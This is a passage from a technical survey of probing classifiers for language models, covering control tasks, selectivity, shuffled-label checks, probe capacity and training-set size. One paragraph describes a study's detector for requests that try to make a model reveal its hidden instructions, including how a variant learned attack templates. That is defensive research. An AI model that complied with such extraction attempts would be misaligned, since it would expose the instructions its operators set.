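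This position is consistent, but it makes probing uninformative about the encoder. The same paper proves that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence itself, provided that different inputs always give different vectors. The same is true of an untrained encoder that meets this condition. Mutual information therefore can't show that training taught the encoder anything about grammar, and the paper calls for a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information. It does matter for that definition whether the probe extracted the tag from the vector or memorized it.

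The paper also points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task. This is correct but a weak objection, because the task is supposed to be solvable only by memorization. The table also starts from the words themselves and stores a label for every word type, while a probe has to recover each word from a vector and fit all the labels into its weights. The linear probe's score of 71.2% shows that this is far from trivial.

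A stronger objection is that control tasks don't resemble language. In a control task, "love" always gets the same label, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. Random labels also lack the regularities that make real tags easier to learn. Accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task therefore come from tasks of different difficulty, and the difference between them, selectivity, has no natural unit. Reporting both accuracies is safer than reporting selectivity alone.

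*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proposes control functions as an alternative. A control function reduces each contextual vector to its word type, and the researcher then measures how much the full vector adds. In English, the initial uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.64 bits for a probe that received only the word's identity, 0.39 bits with static fastText vectors and 0.23 bits with multilingual BERT. Stored word labels cannot explain BERT's gain of 0.41 bits over word identity, because the word-identity probe could store them too. The gain combines two benefits, the use of context and better handling of new words.

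BERT showed a gain over fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. In the other six, the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible in theory. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of training a good probe on limited data, so this method has weaknesses too.

The two sides also disagree about one type of error. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the MLP often labelled singular names ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. The linear probe made this error much less often. They suspect that the MLP combines separate signs of plurality and of being a name to produce a distinction that the encoder does not make. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* replies that the more accurate probe misrepresents the encoder less often overall. Combining two features is different from recalling a word's memorized label, so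 the example is weak evidence for or against selectivity.

### Control accuracy depends on the encoder too

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task, because the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values. They used a linear probe (logistic regression), an MLP and their own method, which leaves GPT-2 frozen, puts 200 trainable vectors in front of the input and has the model predict the tag as its next token.

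| Encoder | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Trained GPT-2 | MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Random GPT-2 | Prompting | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Random GPT-2 | MLP | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Random GPT-2 | Logistic regression | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

Changing the encoder sharply lowered control accuracy for all three probes, and for prompting it fell nearly to the 6.6% that a constant guess would score. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

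Control accuracy depends on both the probe and the representation it reads, as memorization itself does. The ELMo results already implied this, since one probe design had different control scores on different layers. A researcher evaluating a particular probing setup needs to know how much that combination memorizes, but this dependence makes selectivity a poor scale for ranking encoders, or for ranking probes that read different parts of an encoder. In this experiment, the logistic regression probe read only GPT-2's last layer, while the MLP read a weighted mixture of all layers, so the gap between their control scores doesn't come from capacity alone.

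Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, but Li and colleagues consider it the best because it learns almost nothing from the random one. They also see a contradiction between these findings, but both can be true because prompting can memorize word labels only when the network is trained. Researchers would use prompting on a trained network, so the 74.5% is a reason for caution.

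The effect of an untrained encoder also varied, making memorization easier in the ELMo experiment and harder with GPT-2. One likely reason is that the untrained ELMo encoder kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset everything in GPT-2.

### Shuffling labels example by example

In many recent papers on language models, researchers use a simpler check in which they shuffle the labels across individual examples, retrain the probe and confirm that its accuracy drops to chance. Papers often cite Hewitt and Liang for this check, although Hewitt and Liang explicitly contrast their control task with randomizing labels example by example.

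The difference matters because a probe that only memorizes words also drops to chance. Suppose there are two equally common labels and "gazebo" occurs ten times in training, always as a noun. After shuffling, each occurrence is labelled "noun" with probability 1/2. The label the probe stores for "gazebo" is then unrelated to the true label in the test set, so the probe will be right half the time. With more labels, let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the share of test tokens with label *t* and *q*<sub>t</sub> the share of the probe's answers that are *t*. If the answers are unrelated to the true labels, the expected accuracy is the sum of *q*<sub>t</sub>*p*<sub>t</sub> over all labels, which cannot exceed the share of the most common label.

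In the example with 1,000 tokens, the second row describes a hypothetical probe that reads part of speech from the vector and has no access to word identity.

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup by word type | 93.0% | 95.7% | 13% or less |
| Reads part of speech only | 97% | well below 95.7% | 13% or less |

The control task separates the two probes and the shuffled-label check does not. (The second probe would still do better than 13% on the control task, because some tags consist mostly of one word. A probe that recognises the infinitive marker "to" by its tag can learn the random label of "to".)

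The check does catch some other mistakes. If 90% of examples share a label, plain accuracy stays near 90% after shuffling, which shows that accuracy is a misleading measure for that dataset. If a researcher picks the best of many layers by test score, the best shuffled score will also be somewhat above chance. Repeated shuffles show how much scores vary by luck, which is useful with small datasets. But the check misses duplicates shared by the training and test data, and prompts that contain the answer, because these flaws raise scores through a link to the labels that shuffling destroys.

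*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses random labels carefully. They trained linear probes to predict whether a character in a short story acted intentionally, had a choice, could foresee the outcome and so on. They then permuted the training labels within each fold, leaving the activations and test labels unchanged, and accuracy stayed near chance. They take this to show that the real probes depend on the match between labels and representations, and not just on the balance of labels or the fitting procedure, which is about as much as the check can support. They guarded against memorized stories through the train-test split instead, testing each probe for the template-built stories on a type of scenario absent from its training data.

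In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a detector for requests that try to make a language model reveal hidden instructions. The detector is a small MLP that reads the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed sentence appended to the request, rather than the model's activations. When they retrained it with the labels shuffled across samples, its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless request) was 0.50 to 0.53. They take this as confirmation that the detector had not memorized specific samples.

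Their data contain a counterexample. The attacks come from 83 templates, about 58 of which appear in training, with an average of more than a hundred training examples each. A detector that only recognised templates would do well on new examples of the same templates and fall to chance when the labels were shuffled. One of their variants reads the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the request. On Llama 4 Scout it had an AUROC of 0.983 with familiar templates and 0.557 with new ones, so it had probably learned to recognise templates. Shuffled labels would almost certainly have brought it to about 0.5 as well. The evidence that the main detector did not rely on familiar templates is that it scored 0.976 and 0.974 on the same two tests.

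*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) trains probes to predict whether a user's stored preference is relevant to the current request. No item or preference text appears in both the training and test data. Retraining on randomized labels gave an AUROC of about 0.5, and Jang and colleagues credit this result with ruling out contamination and memorized wording. The train-test split had already largely ruled these out. Because the two sets share no preference texts, even a true control task, which assigns one random label to each text, would have given 0.5.

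### Controls for entities, pairs and sentences

The same method works for any item that a probe might recognise and that appears in both the training and test data. The researcher assigns each item one random label, applies it to every example that contains the item, and keeps the probe and the split unchanged. In the detector of Zhang and colleagues, the item would be the attack template.

Aduah and Meyer found it unclear how to extend control tasks to named entities of several words, and they used untrained encoders as a baseline instead. One workable option is to give each whole name a single random label, so that "Lake Victoria" might be labelled "organisation" wherever it appears. If the task also marks where each name begins, the researcher can keep those marks and randomize only the category. A second control, with one random label per word, would show whether the probe can use parts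 of names, such as "Lake".

A control task is harder to design for pairs of words because there is more than one item to memorize. Hewitt and Liang built one for predicting which word in a sentence another word depends on grammatically. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They used rules rather than fixed positions because sentences differ in length.

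The probes also scored high on this control. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of vectors, scored 89.0% on real dependencies and 82.4% on the control. An MLP scored 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7. The paper's text gives the bilinear probe's selectivity as 16.7, but its results table lists 6.6 for this setting and 16.7 for a version with dropout, which randomly blanks inputs during training. The reversal between ELMo's layers is also less consistent here than the paper's summary suggests. Selectivity is higher on the second layer with an MLP (1.4 against −1.0) but slightly lower with the bilinear probe (6.2 against 6.7).

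The rule in this control depends on only one word, so it doesn't test whether a probe can memorize pairs. For a task such as deciding whether one word names a kind of another, a researcher could draw a random label for each pair. But exact pairs seldom recur, so even a probe that memorizes would score low on this control and appear not to memorize. It might still have learned that the answer is usually "yes" when the second word is "animal". Separate controls for the first word, the second word and the pair would test for each kind of memorization.

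Aduah and Meyer consider control tasks inapplicable to whole sentences because the random labels are assigned to words. A control could assign one label per sentence, but this is usually pointless because few sentences occur twice. Templates, topics, people's names and source documents recur more often, so a control can assign a random label to each of those instead.

### When the split makes a control redundant

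If no item occurs in both training and test data, *r* is zero and the ceiling falls to *m*, the score of a constant guess. Every probe then fails the control task, whatever its capacity, and selectivity is accuracy minus a constant.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, justify omitting control tasks with this argument. They trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, with different words in the training, development and test sets. With that split, a control with one label per word would have been uninformative.

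The argument holds only for the item that the split separates. "Apple" and "apples" can still fall on opposite sides, like the variants of "dog" in Pythia's vocabulary, and they have the same number of *p*'s. Datta and colleagues reply that new words are new combinations of subwords, but related forms may still have similar vectors. In this case, a control that gives each base form one random label would not be redundant. Its ceiling would depend on the share of test words whose base form occurs in training, and a high score would mean that the probe can carry labels from one form of a word to another.

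## Choosing the type and capacity of the probe

A linear probe and two MLPs tagged parts of speech almost equally well from ELMo's vectors, but the MLPs could memorize far more random labels. Researchers disagree about whether this is a reason to prefer the linear probe.

### The case for a simple probe

A powerful probe may have learned the task itself, so its high score is not evidence that the encoder contributed. A simple probe has less capacity to memorize labels or work out the property from other features, so when it succeeds, the representation presumably already encoded the property in a form that is easy to extract.

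Another argument for linear probes is that the network could easily use the information they find, since its later layers also take weighted sums of the activations they receive. Belinkov cites Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018), who warn against complex probes because they may infer features that the network does not use.

This premise is the weakest because a network may ignore information that it could easily use. Belinkov also cites experiments in which the features that probes read best differed from those that mattered when the network was trained on the task. Nor does a linear probe's failure show that the property is absent, since the encoder may store it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

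The choice of probe may matter less when the aim is only to rank encoders. Belinkov notes a few studies in which complex probes scored higher than simpler ones but ranked the representations in the same order.

### The case for the best-performing probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* reaches the opposite conclusion from its definition of probing as an estimate of mutual information. Let *H*<sub>q</sub>(*T* | *R*) be a probe's average log loss on new data. It equals

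*H*<sub>q</sub>(*T* | *R*) = *H*(*T* | *R*) + *D*,

where *D* is the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. *D* is never negative, so

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*<sub>q</sub>(*T* | *R*).

In English, the probe on BERT cut the uncertainty about the tag from 3.61 bits to 0.23, so the vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about it. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would have given a valid but looser lower bound of 3.11 bits. A researcher who accepts this definition should therefore search widely for a good probe. Each estimate in the paper comes from the MLP with the lowest validation loss among 50 trained with different depths, sizes and dropout rates.

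The paper's derivation supports choosing the probe with the lowest loss on new data, whatever its size, although its slogan is "bigger probes are better". A large probe that overfits gives a looser bound than a small one that does not. An accurate probe can still have a high log loss if it is overconfident. The bound also applies only to text like the test data. If nearly every test word occurs in training, memorized labels can account for much of the bound, which is then weak evidence about new words.

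The information-theoretic argument is about how much a representation reveals about the property to an ideal reader, whereas the case for simple probes is about how easily that information can be extracted. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* accepts the second framing but warns against measuring ease by counting a probe's layers, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded region if it has enough units.

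The best probe for testing whether a representation contains information about a property is the one with the lowest loss. However, the result of that test is largely known in advance, since nearly any encoder preserves the sentence. A claim that an encoder has learned a property is usually about how easily the property can be extracted, and a restricted probe is the better default for testing that. The choice of restriction is somewhat arbitrary, so it helps to report results for several. Belinkov describes a later proposal by Pimentel and colleagues to plot accuracy against complexity for a range of probes, which shows how much additional capacity each gain in accuracy requires.

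### Ways to limit capacity

Hewitt and Liang tried several restrictions on probes of ELMo's first contextual layer. They reduced the number of hidden units in the MLPs and the rank of the linear probe's weight matrix (a matrix of rank 10 reduces each vector to 10 numbers before computing the scores). They also tried dropout, stopping training early, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights. They then picked one setting per probe by hand that kept both accuracy and selectivity high. Selectivity is accuracy on real labels minus accuracy on random ones.

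The table gives accuracy in percent, with selectivity in brackets. "Dependency edges" is the task of finding the word on which another word depends.

| Task | Probe | No restriction | Dropout of 0.4 | Hand-picked setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.1 (29.8) | 97.0 (33.0) |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.5 (4.1) | 97.2 (16.6) |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 (4.2) | 97.4 (3.4) | 97.2 (15.4) |
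| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 (6.6) | 90.4 (16.7) | 91.0 (7.9) |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 (−0.7) | 93.8 (0.7) | 90.5 (6.2) |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 (1.9) | 94.7 (1.3) | 92.8 (3.0) |

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and cost 0.1 points of accuracy. Almost all of the original capacity was therefore unnecessary for the real task. (One sentence in the paper gives the MLP 45 units, but the results table and other passages say 10.)

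The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe still memorizes. With vectors of 1,000 numbers and 45 tags, the 10-unit MLP and a linear probe of rank 10 both have 10,450 weights, but the MLP scored 80.6% on random labels and the linear probe 64.0%. The MLP also memorized more than the unrestricted linear probe, which scored 71.2% with 45,000 weights. The non-linear step evidently matters more here than the number of weights.

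Dropout was the most popular restriction at the time, but it did not reliably help the MLPs, and it slightly lowered their selectivity on parts of speech. A likely reason is that many entries of a vector contain information about the word's identity, so a probe can still identify the word when some of them are set to zero. Early stopping made little difference on parts of speech but made the MLPs more selective on dependency edges.

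For the bilinear probe, dropout worked much better than the hand-picked setting, with a selectivity of 16.7 versus 7.9. This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that a well-chosen setting beats dropout "in all cases".

Hewitt and Liang allow that an MLP may be worth using for dependency edges, because a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some information about syntax. Without restrictions, the MLPs are more accurate than the bilinear probe by at least 3.3 points. Most of that gap disappears in the hand-picked settings, where the bilinear probe, at 91.0%, beats the one-layer MLP on both accuracy and selectivity, and only the two-layer MLP is more accurate, by 1.8 points. That MLP still scored 89.8% on random labels, so the argument for using it is weak.

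These settings may not carry over to other encoders. Hewitt and Liang chose them using the same development data on which they report results, and they found no simple rule for setting weight decay.

### How much a linear probe can memorize

A linear probe can memorize a lot when its vectors are long. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact amount for two labels. Take *N* points in general position in *d* dimensions. Of the 2<sup>*N*</sup> ways to label them, a linear classifier with an offset can reproduce

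2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For four points in a plane, this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3), or 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two impossible labellings give opposite corners the same label, a pattern called XOR.

According to the formula, a linear probe can fit all 2<sup>*N*</sup> labellings of *N* points when *N* is at most *d* + 1, and exactly half of them when *N* is 2(*d* + 1). Llama 3.1 8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe on one of its layers can fit every labelling of 4,097 examples and half of all labellings of 8,194. The fraction it can fit falls abruptly around 8,194 examples, from all but less than one in a trillion at 7,500 to less than one in a trillion at 9,000.

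Many probing datasets are smaller than that. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to separate true from false answers on three models of about 7 billion parameters. One of their datasets, built from the TruthfulQA benchmark, has 4,135 examples, and each probe trains on about 3,300 of them. On Llama, an unregularized linear probe could fit the training labels perfectly even if they were random, provided the vectors are in general position, so perfect training accuracy would not be evidence that the model encodes whether an answer is true.

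A simpler linear probe, the difference-of-means probe, uses the difference between the average vectors of the two classes as its direction. It does not adjust weights to fit individual examples, but it can still memorize. Suppose it is trained on 1,000 vectors, each made of 4,096 independent random numbers, with random labels. Each training example is included in its own class's average, which shifts its score toward the correct side by about √(4,096/1,000), or 2, standard deviations of the noise from all the other examples. The probe then gets about 98% of its training labels right. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which leaves less room for memorization.

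None of this inflates a test score unless items recur. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 companies, each with one label and ten prompts, for a total of 10,000 vectors. If the ten vectors for a company lie close together, the probe in effect has only 1,000 points to fit, which makes memorization easier than the number of vectors suggests. A random split also puts nearly every company in both the training and test data. The linear probes on static Czech embeddings are a real example.

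### Probe types on current language models

Most recent work on large language models uses logistic regression, difference of means, MLPs or attention probes. The two linear methods are closely related. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction Σ<sup>−1</sup>(*μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>), where *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *μ*<sub>0</sub> are the class averages. Difference of means leaves out Σ<sup>−1</sup>. Logistic regression can therefore give a large weight to a direction in which the vectors barely vary but the classes differ. This helps on data like the training data, but it can hurt on other data if the classes differed in that direction only among the training items.

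An attention probe reads every token of a text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define one whose score is the sum over several heads of

Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*q* · *y*<sub>j</sub>)(*v* · *y*<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*q* · *y*<sub>j</sub>),

where *y*<sub>j</sub> is the vector of token *j* after a small MLP, and each head learns its own *q* and *v*. The vector *q* determines how much each token counts, and *v* turns each token into a score.

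Lee and colleagues found that an MLP had no advantage over a linear probe. Across three models and three datasets, its AUROC stayed within 0.002 of regularized logistic regression's, and both averaged 0.952. The raw difference of means scored 0.834. Regularization improved the score more than a hidden layer did, since logistic regression without it scored 0.928. They suggest that some published gains from complex probes reflect linear baselines with too little regularization.

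However, that experiment did not hold out whole questions. Its 4,135 answers come from TruthfulQA's 817 questions, about five per question, and ordinary stratified folds spread the answers to each question over training and test data. Correct answers to the same question are often close paraphrases, so two probes that tie under this split might still perform differently on new questions.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model took an answer from its own memory or from the prompt. They kept all examples from the same Wikipedia article on the same side of the train-test split. Across three models and two token positions, the MLP's macro-F<sub>1</sub> was 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than logistic regression's. But on questions whose prompt contained the right answer in an unrelated passage, logistic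 regression scored 0.724 and the MLP 0.541, which is close to chance.

In the training data, the answer was visible in the prompt exactly when the correct label was "prompt". The MLP seems to have relied more on this shortcut. The shortcut still worked on new articles but failed on the decoys, so testing on held-out articles could not have revealed the problem. The MLP also combined layers slightly differently, so its hidden layer may not explain the whole difference.

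*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared the two probe types in audio-language models at 19 layers, using a leave-one-group-out protocol. The MLP was 1.0 point worse on average, ranging from 4.1 points worse to 0.4 points better.

The best recent evidence for MLPs comes from Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They appended "True" or "False" to a model's own answers to trivia questions and trained probes to predict whether the added word was correct. They tested the probes on held-out questions and on two datasets not used in training, HaluEval and PopQA. The table gives AUROC on those two datasets. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) estimates Σ<sup>−1</sup>(*μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>) directly. A dash marks a score that did not differ significantly from chance.

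| Model | Test data | Difference of means | Logistic regression | LDA | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PopQA | – | – | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

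The MLP outperforms the linear probe in five of the six rows, and memorized questions cannot explain that. But the task favours the MLP because the label follows an XOR pattern, positive for a correct answer with "True" and for a wrong answer with "False". If the vector encoded the answer's correctness and the appended word as two independent directions, a linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.5, while an MLP could combine the two and solve the task. The linear probes mostly score above 0.5, so the models must already combine the two features to some extent. It is unclear how much of the MLP's lead comes from the probe combining them itself, and Bhandari and colleagues do not resolve this.

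A probe that does poorly on data like its training set can still do better than others when the data shifts. On Qwen, difference of means had an AUROC of only 0.54 on validation questions from the training dataset, against 0.79 for the MLP, but it beat the MLP by 0.10 on PopQA. This may be a quirk of PopQA, where the models often asked for clarification and the scoring counted that as a wrong answer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a similar result for probes tested on medical facts absent from training. Logistic regression and difference of means were close in most writing styles, but in the "note" style difference of means did better on all four models, by an average of 0.070.

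*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on each of 29 datasets after training them on the other 28. The attention probe had the highest average AUROC, 0.918, compared with 0.844 for an MLP. The best AUROC on familiar data was 0.998, so even the attention probe relied partly on features of particular datasets. When all the held-out examples were pooled, the MLP's AUROC fell to 0.747, while a linear probe on averaged tokens scored 0.845. The MLP could still rank examples within a dataset, but its scores were not comparable between datasets, which is a serious flaw in a detector that needs one fixed threshold.

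An attention probe may outperform a linear probe because it selects which tokens to use, rather than because it has more capacity to fit labels. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026), the attention probe significantly outperformed a linear probe at predicting hallucinations before the model answered, even though it ends in ordinary logistic regression. A fair test of whether an encoder encodes a property non-linearly would give both probes the same tokens.

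Chance can also produce a small lead. Kramár and colleagues found that probes, particularly non-linear ones, varied a good deal when they had the same design but different random starting weights. Most of the MLPs in the table above were trained from only one random start.

### When to use a non-linear probe

A non-linear probe is reasonable when the question is whether the information is present at all, or when the probe is a working detector and only its performance on new data matters. For a claim about what an encoder has learned, the researcher should first test a linear probe with tuned regularization and the same tokens and layers as the non-linear one. Bhandari and colleagues found that training LDA, a linear probe, on all 1.22 million examples instead of 20,000 closed 41% of its gap to the MLP on Llama.

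If an MLP still does better, its lead should hold on held-out groups and over several random starts. The researcher can then shrink the hidden layer until accuracy begins to fall, and report control accuracy for the smallest version that keeps the lead. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows why the control is worth running. It describes ten cases in which adding a vector to a model's activations made the model perform a task, although applying the model's own output layer to intermediate layers never recovered the answer. An MLP probe recovered it in five of them. On another task, naming the colour of an object, MLP probes ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 82% of the time, but a control task showed that all six of these results were false positives, caused by how common each colour was. The five successes show that the answers were present, but Nadaf compared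 the MLP with the model's output layer, not with a trained linear probe, which might have found them too.

The researcher should also have a specific reason to expect the encoder to encode the label non-linearly. When the label depends on two features together, as in the true-or-false task, the researcher can train a separate linear probe for each feature. If both probes succeed but a linear probe for the combination fails, the MLP may be combining the features itself, so its score is weak evidence that the encoder represents the combination.

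## Choosing the number of training examples

How much data to train a probe on depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Published results seem to conflict on whether small or large training sets are better. Zhang and Bowman found small training sets useful for separating what an encoder has learned from what a probe can memorize, as did Hewitt and Liang, but the seen-unseen gap in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* was smallest with the largest training set.

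### Trained and untrained encoders with less data

Zhang and Bowman trained the same kind of recurrent network on four tasks: predicting the next word, translating English into German, predicting a neighbouring sentence (skip-thought), and copying the input (autoencoding). They trained MLP probes on all of the labelled sentences, 10% of them, or 1% (about 400 sentences). The probes predicted part of speech and CCG supertags, which are 1,327 fine-grained categories that describe how a word combines with the words around it.

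The table gives percent accuracy for a lookup table of each word's most frequent tag, an untrained encoder, and a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The static vectors come from each network's input layer.

| Source of the prediction | Part of speech, 100% | 10% | 1% | Supertags, 100% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
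| Untrained encoder, static vectors | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
| Untrained encoder, first contextual layer | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Language model, static vectors | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Language model, best contextual layer | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the language model beats the untrained encoder's contextual layer by 3.2 points when the probe trains on all the data, and by 20.3 points when it trains on 1% of it. A researcher who used only the full training set might have concluded that training the encoder hardly mattered.

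To check whether probes on the untrained encoder were memorizing combinations of neighbouring words, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to name a neighbouring word from a single vector, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The untrained encoders did better at this than all the trained ones, so the trained encoders' lead in tagging can't come from holding more information about which words are nearby. This result only concerns the lead, and some of the 96.9% may still rest on memorized labels.

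The rows for static vectors are the clearest evidence in the table, although the paper says little about them. Random static vectors have no structure, so a probe can only memorize them, and its scores stay close to the lookup table's. With the language model's static vectors, the probe scores barely higher than with random ones when it has all the training data (90.6% against 90.2%), but 10.6 points higher when it has 1% of the data (400 sentences). Context cannot explain this, because neither set of vectors has any. The advantage must come mostly from words that were missing from the 400 sentences or appeared only once or twice. The probe could tag these words because the language model had given them vectors similar to those of other words with the same tag. With the full training set, few such words remain in the test data, so the advantage barely affects the score.

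Some of the untrained encoder's collapse, and so some of the 20-point lead, reflects how hard random vectors are to learn from. With 1% of the data, the encoder's contextual layer scores 4.6 points below its own static vectors on parts of speech. The random network mixes neighbouring words into each vector, and these seem to act as noise until the probe has enough examples to use them.

The amount of training data given to the probe can reverse which encoder scores higher. The first layer of an autoencoder trained on 63 million sentences scores below the untrained encoder when the probe is trained on all its data (91.8% against 93.7%), but above it when the probe is trained on 1% (80.1% against 74.5%). Zhang and Bowman write that autoencoders also outperform the untrained encoder with 10%, but their results show this only for supertags.

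### Two effects of a larger training set

A probe's overall accuracy is *rs* + (1 − *r*)*u*, where *r* is again the share of test tokens whose type occurs in training, and *s* and *u* are the accuracies on seen and unseen words. The following invented example compares a trained encoder with random static vectors, from which the probe can only memorize. It assumes that seen and unseen words are equally hard.

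| Training sentences | *r* | Trained: seen | Trained: unseen | Trained: all | Random: seen | Random: unseen | Random: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75 | 96 | 86 | 93.5 | 92 | 30 | 76.5 |
| 40,000 | 0.97 | 97 | 94 | 96.9 | 92 | 30 | 90.1 |

With more data, the probe on the trained encoder learns a more general rule, and its gap falls from 10 points to 3. The encoder's lead over the random vectors also falls, from 17.0 points to 6.8, even though the probe on the random vectors has still learned nothing about unseen words. Only 3% of the test tokens now belong to such words, so errors on them barely lower its overall score.

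Researchers should train a probe on a lot of data if they want it to rely little on memorized labels, and on less data if they want an ordinary test set to reveal such reliance. They can achieve both goals by training on a lot of data and testing on words kept out of training.

### Why selectivity rises when data is scarce

Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400 because they reasoned that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorize. This worked for part-of-speech tagging, where selectivity rose with little loss of accuracy.

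Part of that rise is automatic, because the ceiling on control accuracy falls as *r* falls. If a constant guess is right on 13% of tokens, the ceiling in the invented example is 97.4% with 40,000 sentences and 78.3% with 400. If a probe reaches the ceiling both times by memorizing every word it meets, and scores 96.9% and 93.5% on the real task, its selectivity rises from about −0.5 to about 15 points even though it memorizes just as thoroughly with the smaller training set.

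For dependency edges, cutting the training data significantly lowered accuracy on the real task. Zhang and Bowman's figures show a similar contrast between an easy and a hard task: with 1% of the training data, the language model loses 2.1 points on parts of speech and 9.2 on supertags. Four hundred sentences of newspaper text contain roughly 10,000 words, or fewer than ten per supertag on average, so a probe is unlikely to learn the rarer ones. A low score from a small training set may mean only that the set was too small for the task. In that case, a researcher who took the score as a sign of missing knowledge would underrate the encoder.

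### A static layer that wins with few examples

If a representation encodes a property in an easily extracted form, a probe should need few examples to find it, and the representation's advantage over a cruder one should be largest when data is scarce. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) tested this prediction on BERT in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* and found the opposite.

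Kunz and Kuhlmann used two tasks about English dependencies. In one, the probe received the vectors of a word and of the word it depends on, and predicted the relation between them, such as subject or determiner. In the other, it received the vectors of two words and predicted whether the second depends on the first, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The probe was an MLP with 64 hidden units. They repeatedly halved the number of training examples from 4,096 to 64, and in separate runs halved the number of hidden units from 64 to 1. They compared BERT's layer 6, the best layer for both tasks, with layer 0, which comes before BERT combines information from different words, and averaged the results over five random starts.

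Layer 0 was more accurate than layer 6 with up to 1,024 training examples on the relation task and up to 512 on the yes-or-no task. Layer 6 was more accurate only with more examples than that. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer did not favour layer 6 either, because layers 0 and 6 were almost tied when it had very few units.

An informal look at the errors suggested a reason. Probes on layer 0 were quicker to learn the simplest relations, such as "the" being the determiner of a noun. A word like "the" has a clear, constant vector in layer 0, so the probe can memorize its label from a few examples. A small training set keeps a probe from memorizing thousands of rare words, but not the few dozen most common ones, which recur even in a tiny sample and make up a large part of any text.

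This result is compatible with Zhang and Bowman's. Their smallest training set had more than twice as many labelled words as the largest one here, and their baseline was an untrained network, whereas BERT's layer 0 comes from a trained one. With their smallest training set, their language model's contextual layers still scored 94.8%, well above the 89.7% for its static vectors. A description of a training set as "small" should therefore include the number of examples, and the choice of baseline matters as much as the size.

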